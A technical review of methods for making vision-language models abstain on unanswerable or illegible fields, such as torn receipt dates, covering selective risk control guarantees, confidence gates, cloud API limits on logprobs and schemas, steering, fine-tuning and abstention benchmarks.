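Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold, lowering it step by step and stopping at the first one that fails the test. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and the search stops at 0.80. Kotte also skips thresholds that accept fewer than 20 answers.

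Low error targets require many labels. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 labeled accepted answers, even if none of them are wrong.

### Conformal and selective risk control

Selective risk control means choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target, α. Conformal risk control methods do this with a statistical guarantee that holds for any model. The guarantee requires the labeled and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Kotte makes the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

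The guarantee comes in two strengths. The weaker kind keeps the error rate below α on average, over many possible samples of labeled data. A common rule for this takes the lowest threshold at which

(1 + wrong answers accepted) / (1 + answers accepted) ≤ α.

With the invented totals and a 5% target, this add-one rule sets the threshold at 0.80, because 15/381 is 3.9%. The stronger kind sets it at 0.90, because it requires a stated confidence, such as 95%, that the threshold meets the target.

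The bound also depends on how the developer calculates it. One standard formula, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. For 6 errors in 300 accepted answers and a δ of 0.1, Hoeffding's formula gives 9.1%, while the exact binomial calculation gives about 3.5%.

Every guarantee also has a minimum price in abstentions. If a model's overall error rate is μ and the target is lower, the gate has to reject at least

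(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. The best possible gate would accept every right answer, then add wrong ones until they made up the target share. For a model that is wrong 24% of the time and a target of 10%, it would still have to reject 15.6%.

Real scores do worse than this minimum. In text-only tests, Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six open-weight models and targets between 5% and 20%. The best method certified a threshold for only 80 of them. In the main run, none of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data.

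The guarantees failed when the data changed. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another with a target error rate of 10%, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded it. Adjusting the threshold during use, based on the errors among accepted answers, didn't help. A monitor that received the correct result for every answer, including the rejected ones, stayed within the target in all 16 cases because it abstained whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. In the expenses office, a clerk who corrects rejected fields supplies only part of that feedback, so someone also has to check a random sample of accepted fields.

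Three changes commonly break exchangeability for document systems:

- New document types arrive. When Kumar applied a score trained on invoices to receipts, its calibration error was 0.237. Recalibrating it with labeled receipts cut that to 0.025 and barely changed how well it ranked answers, so the old threshold was the main problem. Even a different mix of familiar cases can matter. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of VLMs on brain scans, warns that a shift in class balance shifts decisions based on estimated probabilities.
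- The provider changes the model. The labeled answers then come from a model that the program no longer uses.
- Fields on the same page fail together. One blurred photograph can spoil the date, the total and the shop's name, so 300 fields from 100 receipts contain less evidence than 300 fields from 300 receipts.

### Per-field guarantees on receipts

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, August 2026) tested these guarantees on 13,859 field values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were correct. The model received only the receipts' OCR text, not the page images, so the results don't cover errors in reading a photograph.

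Gurram's contract is to accept as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among those accepted at or below the target, and to send the rest to review. The score combined the model's stated confidence, agreement among three answers, and three checks of the value against the text. One of these checks divided a value's support by the number of places where it appeared, so a bare "2" that appeared eight times kept an eighth of its support.

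The usual approach, which is to fit a score and then apply the add-one rule, failed in three ways.

The first was the clustering of errors by receipt, which meant the calibration data contained only about half as much evidence as the number of fields suggested. In the invented example, 6 errors in 300 would count as roughly 3 in 150, and the upper bound would rise from 3.9% to 5.1%.

Gurram also found that fitting the score and choosing the threshold on the same receipts makes the score look better than it is. With a target error rate of 10%, a flexible score accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of trials. Using separate receipts for the two steps reduced the share of fields accepted to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reserves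 separate data for choosing the score, setting the gate and calibrating the predictions.

The third failure came from tied scores. A software fault had set one signal to zero for every field, leaving large groups of fields with identical scores. A threshold has to accept or reject such a group as a whole, and the smallest set it could accept had an error rate of 11.4%. Deliberately setting the same signal to zero in an earlier, intact dataset cut the share of fields accepted with a strong guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%. Stated confidence can cause the same problem, since models tend to give many answers the same high score.

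The table shows the results after Gurram corrected these problems as far as each method allowed. Each figure is an average over 40 random splits of the receipts into calibration and test halves.

| Guarantee | Coverage, 10% target | Actual error rate | Trials over target | Coverage, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average, flexible score | 32.6% | 9.7% | 45% | 12.4% |
| On average, simple score with grouped fields | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% | 11.9% |
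| With 90% confidence, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% | 4.7% |
| The same, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% | – |
| With 90% confidence, whole receipts treated as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% | – |

The error rate of the method in the first row exceeded 10% in nearly half the trials, although that method looks the most useful. The method in the last row makes the most realistic assumption, but it accepted no fields in 19 of the 40 trials. It also limits the average error rate per receipt, not the error rate across all accepted fields.

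Coverage was low partly because extraction was poor. With 49% of values correct and a 10% error target, even a perfect score could accept only 54% of all values. On a set of forms where 67.6% of values were correct, the flexible score accepted 49.1% at the 10% target and 21.1% at the 5% target.

Gurram then applied the first row's procedure, without further tuning, to receipts processed by two other models. The procedure stayed within the 10% target on average, but coverage fell to 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. The methods with a 90% confidence guarantee accepted at most 0.5% of fields with either model.

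An audit suggests that the accepted fields were more accurate than the table shows. Three people checked 149 of them and found 2 wrong, or 1.3%. Gurram attributes the difference to automatic labels that marked some correct values as errors. But only 21% of the flagged errors in the audit were correct values, and adjusting for that would lower the table's 9.7% error rate to about 7.7%. Either false alarms were much more common among high-scoring fields, or the audit sample had unusually few errors.

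### Gates tested on images

Results from page images are more encouraging. The system in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* adds evidence from outside the model. It checks whether the print is legible, compares the value's position with similar documents, applies content rules and asks a second VLM for the same value. A classifier trained on labeled fields combines these signals into one score. The table compares how many fields the system could accept at each error target using this score and using only the models' stated confidence.

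| Documents | System, 5% target | System, 10% target | Stated confidence, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 0.1–1.6% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 0.1–7.0% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 0.1–2.9% |

On the real invoices, the two models got 52% and 54% of values right, so no gate on either model alone could have accepted more than about 60% at the 10% target. The system came fairly close to that limit. It is weakest on layouts it hasn't seen before, which may rarely affect a bank that processes the same forms repeatedly but is a bigger problem for an expenses office that receives receipts from shops everywhere. The paper describes no adjustment for fields that fail together, so its statistical guarantee may be too optimistic.

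*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to accept or reject a model's reading using only its text output. The program sends the model the original image and four slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled copies, then discards any reading too long to fit in the picture. At the default setting, it accepts the most common reading if at least half of the remaining readings match it and the others are close. With three VLMs and two sets of photographed words, it accepted 89.0% to 96.2% of readings.

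This image-based gate is good at stopping wildly wrong output. On one set, a threshold on the token probabilities of LLaVA-Phi3 accepted 90.0% of readings, and about 2% of those needed at least twice as many character corrections as the true text had characters. The image-based gate accepted 89.5%, and only 0.03% of those were that bad. But only 77% of the readings it accepted were exactly right, so it could easily let through a 7 misread as a 1. It also took 4.5 times as long as a single call. Gong and colleagues recommend recording the gate's settings with the model version and re-evaluating the gate if agreement or coverage changes noticeably.

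### An instruction, a gate or both

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared a prompt that told the model to abstain when evidence was insufficient, a gate, and a combination that abstained if either one did. The test was text-only. For each question, the program measured agreement among three answers (A), similarity after rewording the question (P), and the share of the answer's words that appeared in the supplied text (C). It abstained when

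1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55.

Of the 50 questions, 10 had enough evidence to answer. The other 40 had missing, irrelevant or conflicting evidence, or came with pressure to answer anyway. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, then the percentage of answers that were wrong or should have been abstentions.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62 / 38 | 98 / 0 | 80 / 20 | 98 / 0 |
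| GPT-4o | 70 / 30 | 98 / 0 | 82 / 18 | 98 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 / 50 | 94 / 6 | 76 / 24 | 96 / 4 |

Hintsanen concludes that neither method is enough alone, but the results in the table give little reason to add this gate. The combination did no better than the instruction alone for the two GPT-4o models, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the difference was one question. It also needs about 22 calls per question. The gate's one advantage was that it answered all 10 answerable questions, whereas the instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain on one.

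The gate did worst when two sources disagreed, and both GPT-4o models answered 70% of those questions. They picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the answer's words appeared in the text, so all three signals looked good. A receipt with both a purchase date and a return-by date could cause the same failure.

A second test used 100 questions with no supporting text. Abstaining was always correct, so a gate that always abstained would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction only 62% of the time, while the gate abstained on 98% to 100% of questions for all three models. Much of the gate's success comes from its formula, because C is zero when there is no text and an answer then passes only if the other two signals are high.

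All three models are old and come from one company, so the comparison needs repeating with current VLMs. But it illustrates why a developer might keep a gate even with a good prompt. The gate still works if a model stops following the instruction, though it requires extra calls and signals that can detect the errors the prompt misses.

### Reviewing the rejected answers

Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system had processed 955 documents by January 2026. It sent a document to a person if the document failed a check or the system's confidence fell below a threshold, typically 80% to 90%. A review took about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. On a sample of 100 documents, human corrections raised accuracy from 92.5% to 98.5%. About 15% of documents needed review, but the paper reports a 97% automation rate because it counts every document that didn't have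 to go to another system as automated.

The two researchers, one of whom works for the vendor, project that an office with 100,000 invoices a year would need 7 workers instead of 23. The measured times imply far fewer workers in both cases. Reviewing 15,000 invoices at 45 seconds each takes about 190 hours, and processing all 100,000 by hand takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The projection includes overhead such as supervision, but it assigns 20 people to manual data entry and validation alone, so the review times are better evidence than the staffing figures.

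Field coverage can overstate how much work a gate saves, because a clerk has to open the receipt if even one field fails. If a gate accepted each of three fields 72% of the time, independently, only 37% of receipts would need no review. That share would be higher if failures clustered on the same receipts.

Medical imaging systems have been sending uncertain cases to people for longer, though most use specialized classifiers instead of VLMs. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) cites a 2017 study of diabetic eye disease in which referring the least confident cases raised accuracy on the rest. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a brain-scan classifier was about 96% accurate on all cases and 98% accurate on the rest after deferring the least certain 5%. The paper calls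 this deferral rule a candidate because it didn't test the rule on unusual or degraded scans.

In the MASAI breast cancer screening trial, which used AI to support mammogram reading, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3% with no drop in the cancer detection rate, according to *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*.

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a study in which replacing one of two readers with AI halved the initial readings but roughly quadrupled the cases sent to arbitration. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving screen-reading would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload in Norway, because each reading takes just 30 to 60 seconds.

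The benefit also depends on what reviewers do with the cases they receive. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a retrospective study, software would have sent radiologists 13,515 of 93,319 images, chosen because they looked positive, not because confidence was low. These included 229 of the 273 tuberculosis cases. Radiologists working alone had identified 70, so the gain depends on whether they would recognize the other 159 or trust the software's flags. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which tests confidence scores for medical VLMs, lists the human factors of deferral as an open question.

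The expenses office faces a smaller version of this problem. A clerk who sees 41.80 already filled in may confirm it without looking closely at the blurred digit, so it may be safer to hide the rejected value until the clerk has entered a reading. The clerk can't read the torn-off date any better than the model can, so the review form needs its own "cannot determine" option.

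## What cloud APIs withhold

Prompts, escape values and simple gates work through any API. Other ways of getting a model to abstain require access to its probabilities, activations or parameters. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model has all of these, but a developer using a cloud API has only what the provider exposes, which can vary by model.

| Control | Self-hosted model | Cloud API, late 2026 | What remains |
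|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Every token at every step | Often missing on newer models | Repeated answers, OCR checks, a second model as scorer |
| Schema language | Anything the decoding software supports | Part of JSON Schema, with limits that vary by provider | Escape values written as text, checks in code |
| Refusal signal | Whatever the host builds | Safety refusals only | A status field in the schema |
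| Activations and parameters | Steering and any kind of training | No activations, fine-tuning on some models | Prompts and gates |
| Stability | The host decides when anything changes | The provider decides | Regular recalibration |

### Token probabilities

Software that runs an open-weight model can record the probability of every possible token. For the blurred total, it can show that a 1 was almost as likely as the 7 the model wrote.

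Google has stopped returning logprobs for some newer models. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply in August 2026 stated that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended, but gave no reason. The reply didn't address J_Kvt's question about future models, so developers need to test Gemini 4 separately.

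Whether OpenAI returns logprobs depends on the model and its settings. According to users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, some GPT-5 models reject requests for them with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Users got logprobs from several versions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, including with reasoning turned off. One user tested four of these models. All four returned the logprob of each generated token, but three failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives at each step. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini failed. The logprobs of the generated tokens are enough to calculate a sequence probability, but calculating token entropy also requires the alternatives.

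Enforcing a schema can remove even the basic logprobs. A user in another thread on the forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, sent GPT-5.1 the message "Hello!" with and without a schema. The API returned nine logprobs without the schema but an empty list, and no error, with it. GPT-4.1 did return logprobs with a schema. These are all user reports about particular versions, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults or changed the rules for GPT-6.

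The sample Claude responses in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include the text, the stop reason and token counts, but no token probabilities.

A developer who wants a gate based on logprobs should therefore send a test request with the final model, schema and reasoning setting, and check that the logprobs list isn't empty. If the schema is the problem, the program can first request a free-form answer with logprobs, then format it with a second call. If reasoning is the problem, turning it off may reduce accuracy by more than the logprobs are worth. In Althoubi's text-only tests, a high logprob for an answer that followed reasoning could even be a sign that the answer was wrong.

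### Schema limits and a 40-field form

The expenses program has only three fields, but a tax or insurance form might have 40. Any of them could be blank or illegible, so the developer would want every field to allow null.

OpenAI allows a schema up to 5,000 properties, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values in total, so 40 nullable fields fit easily.

OpenAI's guide also warns that the model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. The guide suggests prompting the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. That could help with a holiday photograph uploaded by mistake, but a torn receipt is harder because almost everything on it does fit the schema.

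Anthropic's limits are much tighter. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request can have at most 16 parameters with union types, such as "string or null", and 24 optional ones, counted across all the enforced schemas it contains. Forty nullable fields would exceed the first limit by 24. The developer has four main ways around it:

- Make 16 fields nullable and the other 24 optional. This uses up both limits exactly, and the API may still reject the schema because of separate limits on the size of the compiled grammar. An omitted field could also mean either that the value is missing or that the model overlooked it.
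- Split the form into three requests with 16, 16 and 8 nullable fields. Each request has to include the image, so the program pays for it three times.
- Make every field a required string or enum and use "cannot_determine" as the escape value. These aren't union types, so they don't count toward the limit. Code then has to convert the totals to numbers. The date field can't use the API's built-in date format, which would block the escape value.
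- Ask for a list in which each entry has a field name and a nullable value. The schema then defines only one union-typed parameter. But the API can't require 40 entries, because the highest minimum length it enforces is one, so code has to check for missing fields.

The third option is probably the simplest for most forms. It also works for the more detailed receipt schema, where each field has its own evidence, status, reason and value. Only the value is a union, and it can become a plain string that the code ignores when the status is "cannot_determine".

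Two smaller details of Anthropic's API could also break an abstention system. The output always puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional evidence field would come after a required value, too late to influence it. The API also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of enum values, especially after a space. The model might return "cannot Determine" for "cannot determine", and code that looks for an exact match would miss the abstention. Replacing the space with an underscore makes this less likely, and ignoring case when matching solves it.

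Anthropic doesn't enforce numeric ranges in output schemas, while OpenAI does except on fine-tuned models. The lack of enforcement matters little, because a range check usually works better in application code. Suppose the maximum total is 500 and the model misses the decimal point in 47.80. If the schema's range isn't enforced, the model writes 4780, which code can reject. If it is enforced, the decoder might block the final zero and leave 478, which looks plausible.

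Anthropic warns that a JSON field asking for the model's reasoning may trigger a safety refusal, though developers can ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. A field for visible evidence should therefore be acceptable, but one named "reasoning", like the field in Lin's text experiment, might trigger a refusal. Claude can still reason before it writes the JSON, because the schema doesn't constrain its thinking.

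### Refusal signals

The refusal signals that OpenAI and Anthropic document are for safety refusals, though an API could also have a separate signal for "the image doesn't settle this". OpenAI puts safety refusals in a field called "refusal". If a model abstains on the torn date, that field stays empty and the response looks like any other completed answer.

Anthropic's API marks a refusal with a special stop reason and usually a category. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms under its usage policy. A null category means only that the refusal fits none of these five.

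Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the stop reason marking a safety refusal comes from classifiers, separate software that checks for policy violations. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text without that stop reason.

A poorly written program could record a safety refusal as an abstention. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, the API reports success and returns empty content. If the code turns empty content into null fields, the receipt will look as if nothing on it was legible. A refusal can also interrupt the output after the date but before the total. Code should therefore check the stop reason and discard any partial output before looking for escape values.

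Developers who host a model themselves can build the missing signal from its activations, as He and Chen did with their classifier. For developers who use a cloud API, the closest substitute is the status field in the schema.

### Logit bias

A host can make abstention more likely without changing the prompt or the model. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which the software then converts into a probability. Logit bias adds a fixed number, b, to the logit of the escape value, which multiplies the escape value's probability relative to every other token by eᵇ.

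Suppose a model reading the torn receipt assigns a probability of 0.10 to null and 0.60 to an invented date, each treated as a single token. A decoder that picks the most probable token will choose null if eᵇ is greater than 6, which requires a bias b above about 1.8. On another receipt, a readable date has a probability of 0.98 and null has 0.001, so the decoder would choose null only if the bias exceeded about 6.9. A bias of 2 would therefore prevent the invented date and keep the real one. In practice, some readable dates will have low probabilities and some invented ones will have high probabilities, so any bias will lead to some errors.

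OpenAI has offered logit bias on some models, but such a setting normally affects a token wherever it could appear. Making `null` more likely for the date would also make it more likely for the total. Someone hosting their own model can limit the bias to one field.

If the API returns enough alternatives, application code can get the same result without changing the decoder. It abstains whenever

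ln(p(best answer) / p(null)) < b.

This needs the logprobs of both tokens, so the reported failures with alternatives on some GPT-5 models would block it.

### Feature steering

Feature steering goes further by changing a model's activations while it reads the prompt. *Dr. No* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The method, published in November 2026, has four steps:

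1. Build 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images. In 20,000 of them, the image is the wrong one, an object is absent, a premise is false or the right option is missing.
2. Keep the questions that the model handles correctly. Find the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering.
3. For each new question, measure how active the abstention features already are and convert this into a number, g, between 0 and 1.
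4. Change the activations, h, at one layer to h + gα(v_A − v_C). Here v_A and v_C are the combined directions of the abstention and answering features, and α sets the strength.

Because g is small when the abstention features are inactive, the method should have little effect on the model's responses to answerable questions. It added about 1% to the running time.

The main test used LLaVA 1.6, the older model from the *Dr. No* prompt test. The table compares steering against prompts, thresholds and logit bias. The first three result columns are from UNK-VQA, and the last is the average score on the paired benchmark from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. All results are percentages.

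| Method | Access needed | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean | Paired benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Text | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| Abstention prompt | Text | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 46.8 |
| Stated confidence, with threshold | Text | 29.2 | 48.4 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Semantic entropy, with threshold | Text | 29.7 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 43.9 |
| Average logprob, with threshold | Logprobs | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
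| P(True), with threshold | Logprobs | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Logit bias | Logits | 31.2 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 40.2 |
| Steering | Activations | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Steering and prompt | Activations | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 | 49.2 |

Steering narrowly had the best harmonic mean on UNK-VQA, with a 95% confidence interval of 38.0 to 39.5, compared with 36.9 to 38.8 for P(True). Even with steering, less than a third of the model's answers to answerable questions were correct.

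On the paired benchmark, a logprob threshold beat steering alone. Adding the abstention prompt put steering slightly ahead, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and combining steering with the prompt severely reduced accuracy on answerable UNK-VQA questions. Steering worked best when the question didn't fit the image and worst when the correct option was missing. Results for Qwen3.5-2B were similar. Steering narrowly led on UNK-VQA (39.6 against 38.3 for P(True)), while an entropy threshold scored higher on the paired benchmark (55.7 against 53.8).

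The choice of features seems to matter. When *Dr. No* steered with random features instead, the harmonic mean was 35.6, about the same as without steering.

Logit bias may work better than the table shows. The main comparison used a bias of 1, but a bias of 2 reached a harmonic mean of 38.0, close to the score for steering. At a bias of 5, LLaVA answered only 9.2% of the answerable questions correctly. The paired results for logit bias are less trustworthy. A bias of 0.5 toward abstention apparently cut correct abstentions on questions that didn't fit the image from 78.1% to 56.3%. It should have raised them, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

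For LLaVA, losing access to logprobs would matter more than losing access to activations. The best threshold that needs only text scored 43.9 on the paired benchmark, about four points below the best one that uses logprobs. Steering, which requires activations, improved on thresholds by little or nothing. These results come from one old model, so they don't establish how large either gap would be for a current cloud model.

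### Fine-tuning on unanswerable pairs

The most thorough change a host can make is to train the model to abstain. Chandu and colleagues built CertainlyUncertain for this purpose, a set of about 178,000 questions about images that pairs answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones. For some pairs, software erased an object from a photograph so that a question about it no longer had an answer. For others, GPT-4 wrote both questions from a detailed caption. An expenses office could make similar pairs by erasing the date from readable receipts.

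The table shows how training affected Qwen-VL-Chat, an older VLM. "General data" means LLaVA's ordinary instruction examples, and VQAv2 is a standard test of answerable image questions.

| Version | Accuracy on CertainlyUncertain | Calibration error | UNK-VQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 0.79 | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Original with a threshold | 66.9% | 0.62 | – | – |
| Trained on general data | 62.6% | 0.68 | 38.0% | 77.3% |
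| Trained on CertainlyUncertain | 78.6% | 0.31 | 60.7% | 69.8% |
| Trained on both | 79.7% | 0.37 | 59.7% | 77.3% |

Training on CertainlyUncertain raised accuracy by almost 15 points, while the confidence threshold raised it by 3. General data alone didn't help, so the gain came from the contrasting questions and not just from more training. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how the test was made, because the same process produced the training and test questions. The improvement on UNK-VQA, which was made separately, is better evidence that the model learned something general. The UNK-VQA test used a different setup from the one in *Dr. No*, so the scores aren't comparable.

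Training only on these pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, and adding general data fixed this. The drop was much larger for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where Chandu and colleagues added the pairs during the model's original instruction training. Its VQAv2 score was 50.0% with the pairs alone, 76.9% with general data alone and 77.4% with both. An office that trains a model on altered receipts should therefore include plenty of ordinary ones.

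Training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had gotten wrong worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with 78.3% accuracy. Preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another, reached only 69.3% and barely changed calibration.

Questions made by automatically erasing objects from images need checking. One of the researchers reviewed about 6,000 such test questions and found roughly 1,200 invalid, for example because the object was still visible. The training questions had no such review, so some of them probably taught the model to abstain when the answer was in the picture.

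Cloud fine-tuning gives developers part of this control. OpenAI lets them fine-tune some models, but its schema feature doesn't enforce number ranges, text patterns or formats such as dates on the fine-tuned versions. Developers also can't inspect or copy the resulting parameters. If a provider doesn't offer fine-tuning for the chosen model, prompts and gates are the main substitutes.

### Keeping a threshold valid

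A team that hosts its own model can keep the same model, decoding software and image processing for years, and then needs to recalibrate only when the receipts change. On a cloud service, the provider can also change any of those three parts.

Cloud APIs can withhold control over sampling settings such as temperature. According to LiteLLM, a tool that gives programs a common interface to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. For Claude Sonnet 5, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service ignores the temperature and related settings. A user in the GPT-5.2 thread suspected that OpenAI might also be accepting a temperature without using it.

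Repeated answers can vary at the default temperature, so the developer can still compute agreement scores. But the developer can't raise the temperature to look for disagreement that the default doesn't reveal, or set it to zero for more consistent output. A silently ignored setting is worse than an error because the program may rely on a temperature that was never applied. Sending the same receipt 20 times at two temperature settings gives a rough check of whether the setting has any effect. The developer should choose the agreement threshold at the temperature the service actually uses.

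Resizing can make a legible total unreadable before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *Vision* lists a maximum length and a maximum number of 28-by-28-pixel patches for each image, and the API shrinks anything larger. Under those limits, a 3,000-by-4,000-pixel phone photograph would shrink to about 1,660 by 2,210 pixels on newer Claude models and 950 by 1,270 on older ones. A digit 30 pixels tall would shrink to about 17 pixels on the newer models and 10 on the older ones.

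The API may shrink a photograph before the model reads it, so a clerk who opens the original may not see why the model abstained or read a clear 7 as a 1. The developer can crop the photograph to the receipt before upload, which leaves more pixels for the text, or set the API to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them. Self-hosted models also have resolution limits, but the host can inspect the resized image.

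If a safety classifier blocks a request and the developer has turned on Anthropic's fallback feature, the API can pass the request to another Claude model. A threshold calibrated for the first model may not suit the second. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the program can apply a separate threshold or send the receipt to a clerk. The classifier should block few receipts, though it might block one for laboratory supplies.

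Cloud providers eventually retire their models. Developers who host a model themselves can keep using its weights, but those who rely on a cloud API have to switch to another model, which may require changing more than the model name in the request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists breaking changes. A program that computes its confidence score from Gemini 2.5 Flash's logprobs would lose that score on moving to Gemini 3.

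The developer should therefore keep the original images of the labeled receipts, including the torn ones. The correct dates and totals don't change with the model, so recalibration mostly means running the same images again and choosing new thresholds. Doing this before switching models shows whether the new one returns more made-up dates or abstains too often. The developer should also add some new receipts each time, to avoid tuning repeatedly on the same ones.

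### Why providers withhold controls, and what they offer instead

Providers explain only some of these limits. Anthropic says it caps union types because the computation needed to compile them grows exponentially. Neither the reply on Google's forum nor OpenAI's error message includes a reason for withholding logprobs.

One possible reason for withholding logprobs is to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic cites distillation-related abuse in explaining how it phased in restrictions on Claude's thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning. Logprobs would also be useful for distillation because they show how the model rated other tokens as well as the one it wrote, so the same motive is plausible, but this is an inference.

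In return, a developer using a cloud API may get a model that abstains better. In PhantomFill's text-only tests, GPT-5.5 used escape values far more reliably than the open-weight models. The largest open-weight model tested had 26 billion parameters, so bigger ones may do better. Cloud models also varied, and two of the Claude models often ignored the escape values.

Full access doesn't make up for a model that almost always invents a date, because a confident invention can still pass a gate based on logprobs. The expenses office should compare complete systems on the same readable and torn receipts, pairing the open-weight model with the best gate that can be built from its logprobs and activations, and the cloud model with the best gate that can be built from its text output. It could also test a combination of the two, like the one in *VERDICT*.

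## How reliably models abstain on images

In tests published between July 2025 and August 2026, VLMs usually answered unanswerable questions about images when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. An explicit instruction helped, sometimes a great deal, but it also made some models abstain on questions they could have answered. Results depend heavily on what makes the question unanswerable, so a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another.

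Two earlier benchmarks altered ordinary image questions so that they had no answer. UNK-VQA changed the image or the wording. MM-UPD, the paired benchmark from "Unsolvable Problem Detection", removed the right option or gave the question an image or options that didn't fit it. Later benchmarks add staged photographs, rendered rooms, video, long documents and search results.

### Photographs

*MoHoBench*, presented by Zhu, Duan and colleagues in January 2026, tested 28 VLMs on 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. Every question counts as unanswerable because it needs outside context, has a false premise, is too vague or asks for an opinion. Four VLMs wrote the questions, and at least three of them were also tested. On average, the VLMs abstained on 21.3% of the questions, with rates ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision.

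The average probably understates how reliably VLMs abstain in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, and then tested some of the same models again.

On a sample of 1,000 questions, five models abstained on an average of 66.6% of those with a false premise, 30.4% of those that needed outside context, 12.2% of the vague ones and 3.5% of those about matters of opinion. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, one of the five, refused more than 30% of opinion questions, because that would put the average above 6% even if the other four refused none. A question about a torn-off date differs from one with a false premise because nothing in the picture contradicts it.

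Adding noise to the images made all five models abstain less, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although the questions were just as unanswerable as before. Some of these drops are small, but abstention fell in all ten comparisons (two kinds of noise on five models). Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can still pick out patterns in a noisy image and so overestimates what it can see. This fits Madhusudhan and colleagues' finding that models try to make sense of degraded evidence instead of abstaining. A model could therefore be more likely to invent a date if the photograph of the receipt is grainy.

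Training on examples of good refusals raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention rate from 28.9% to 98.9%, but the score for its explanations fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Accuracy on the MMMU exam questions fell by only one point, so the model hadn't learned to refuse everything. But exam questions are very different from the benchmark's, and the trained model might still abstain too often on ordinary questions about photographs.

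*VisionTrap* (July 2025) has 1,500 questions about 300 images of things that don't exist, such as a mechanical horse. One version of the prompt listed four wrong answers and told the model to return 5 if it was uncertain. The other left out the answers. The table shows the range of abstention rates across three kinds of image.

| Model | Wrong answers listed | No answers listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48–74% | 69–93% |
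| GPT-4.1 | 14–34% | 50–81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29% | 47–70% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4% | 95–98% |

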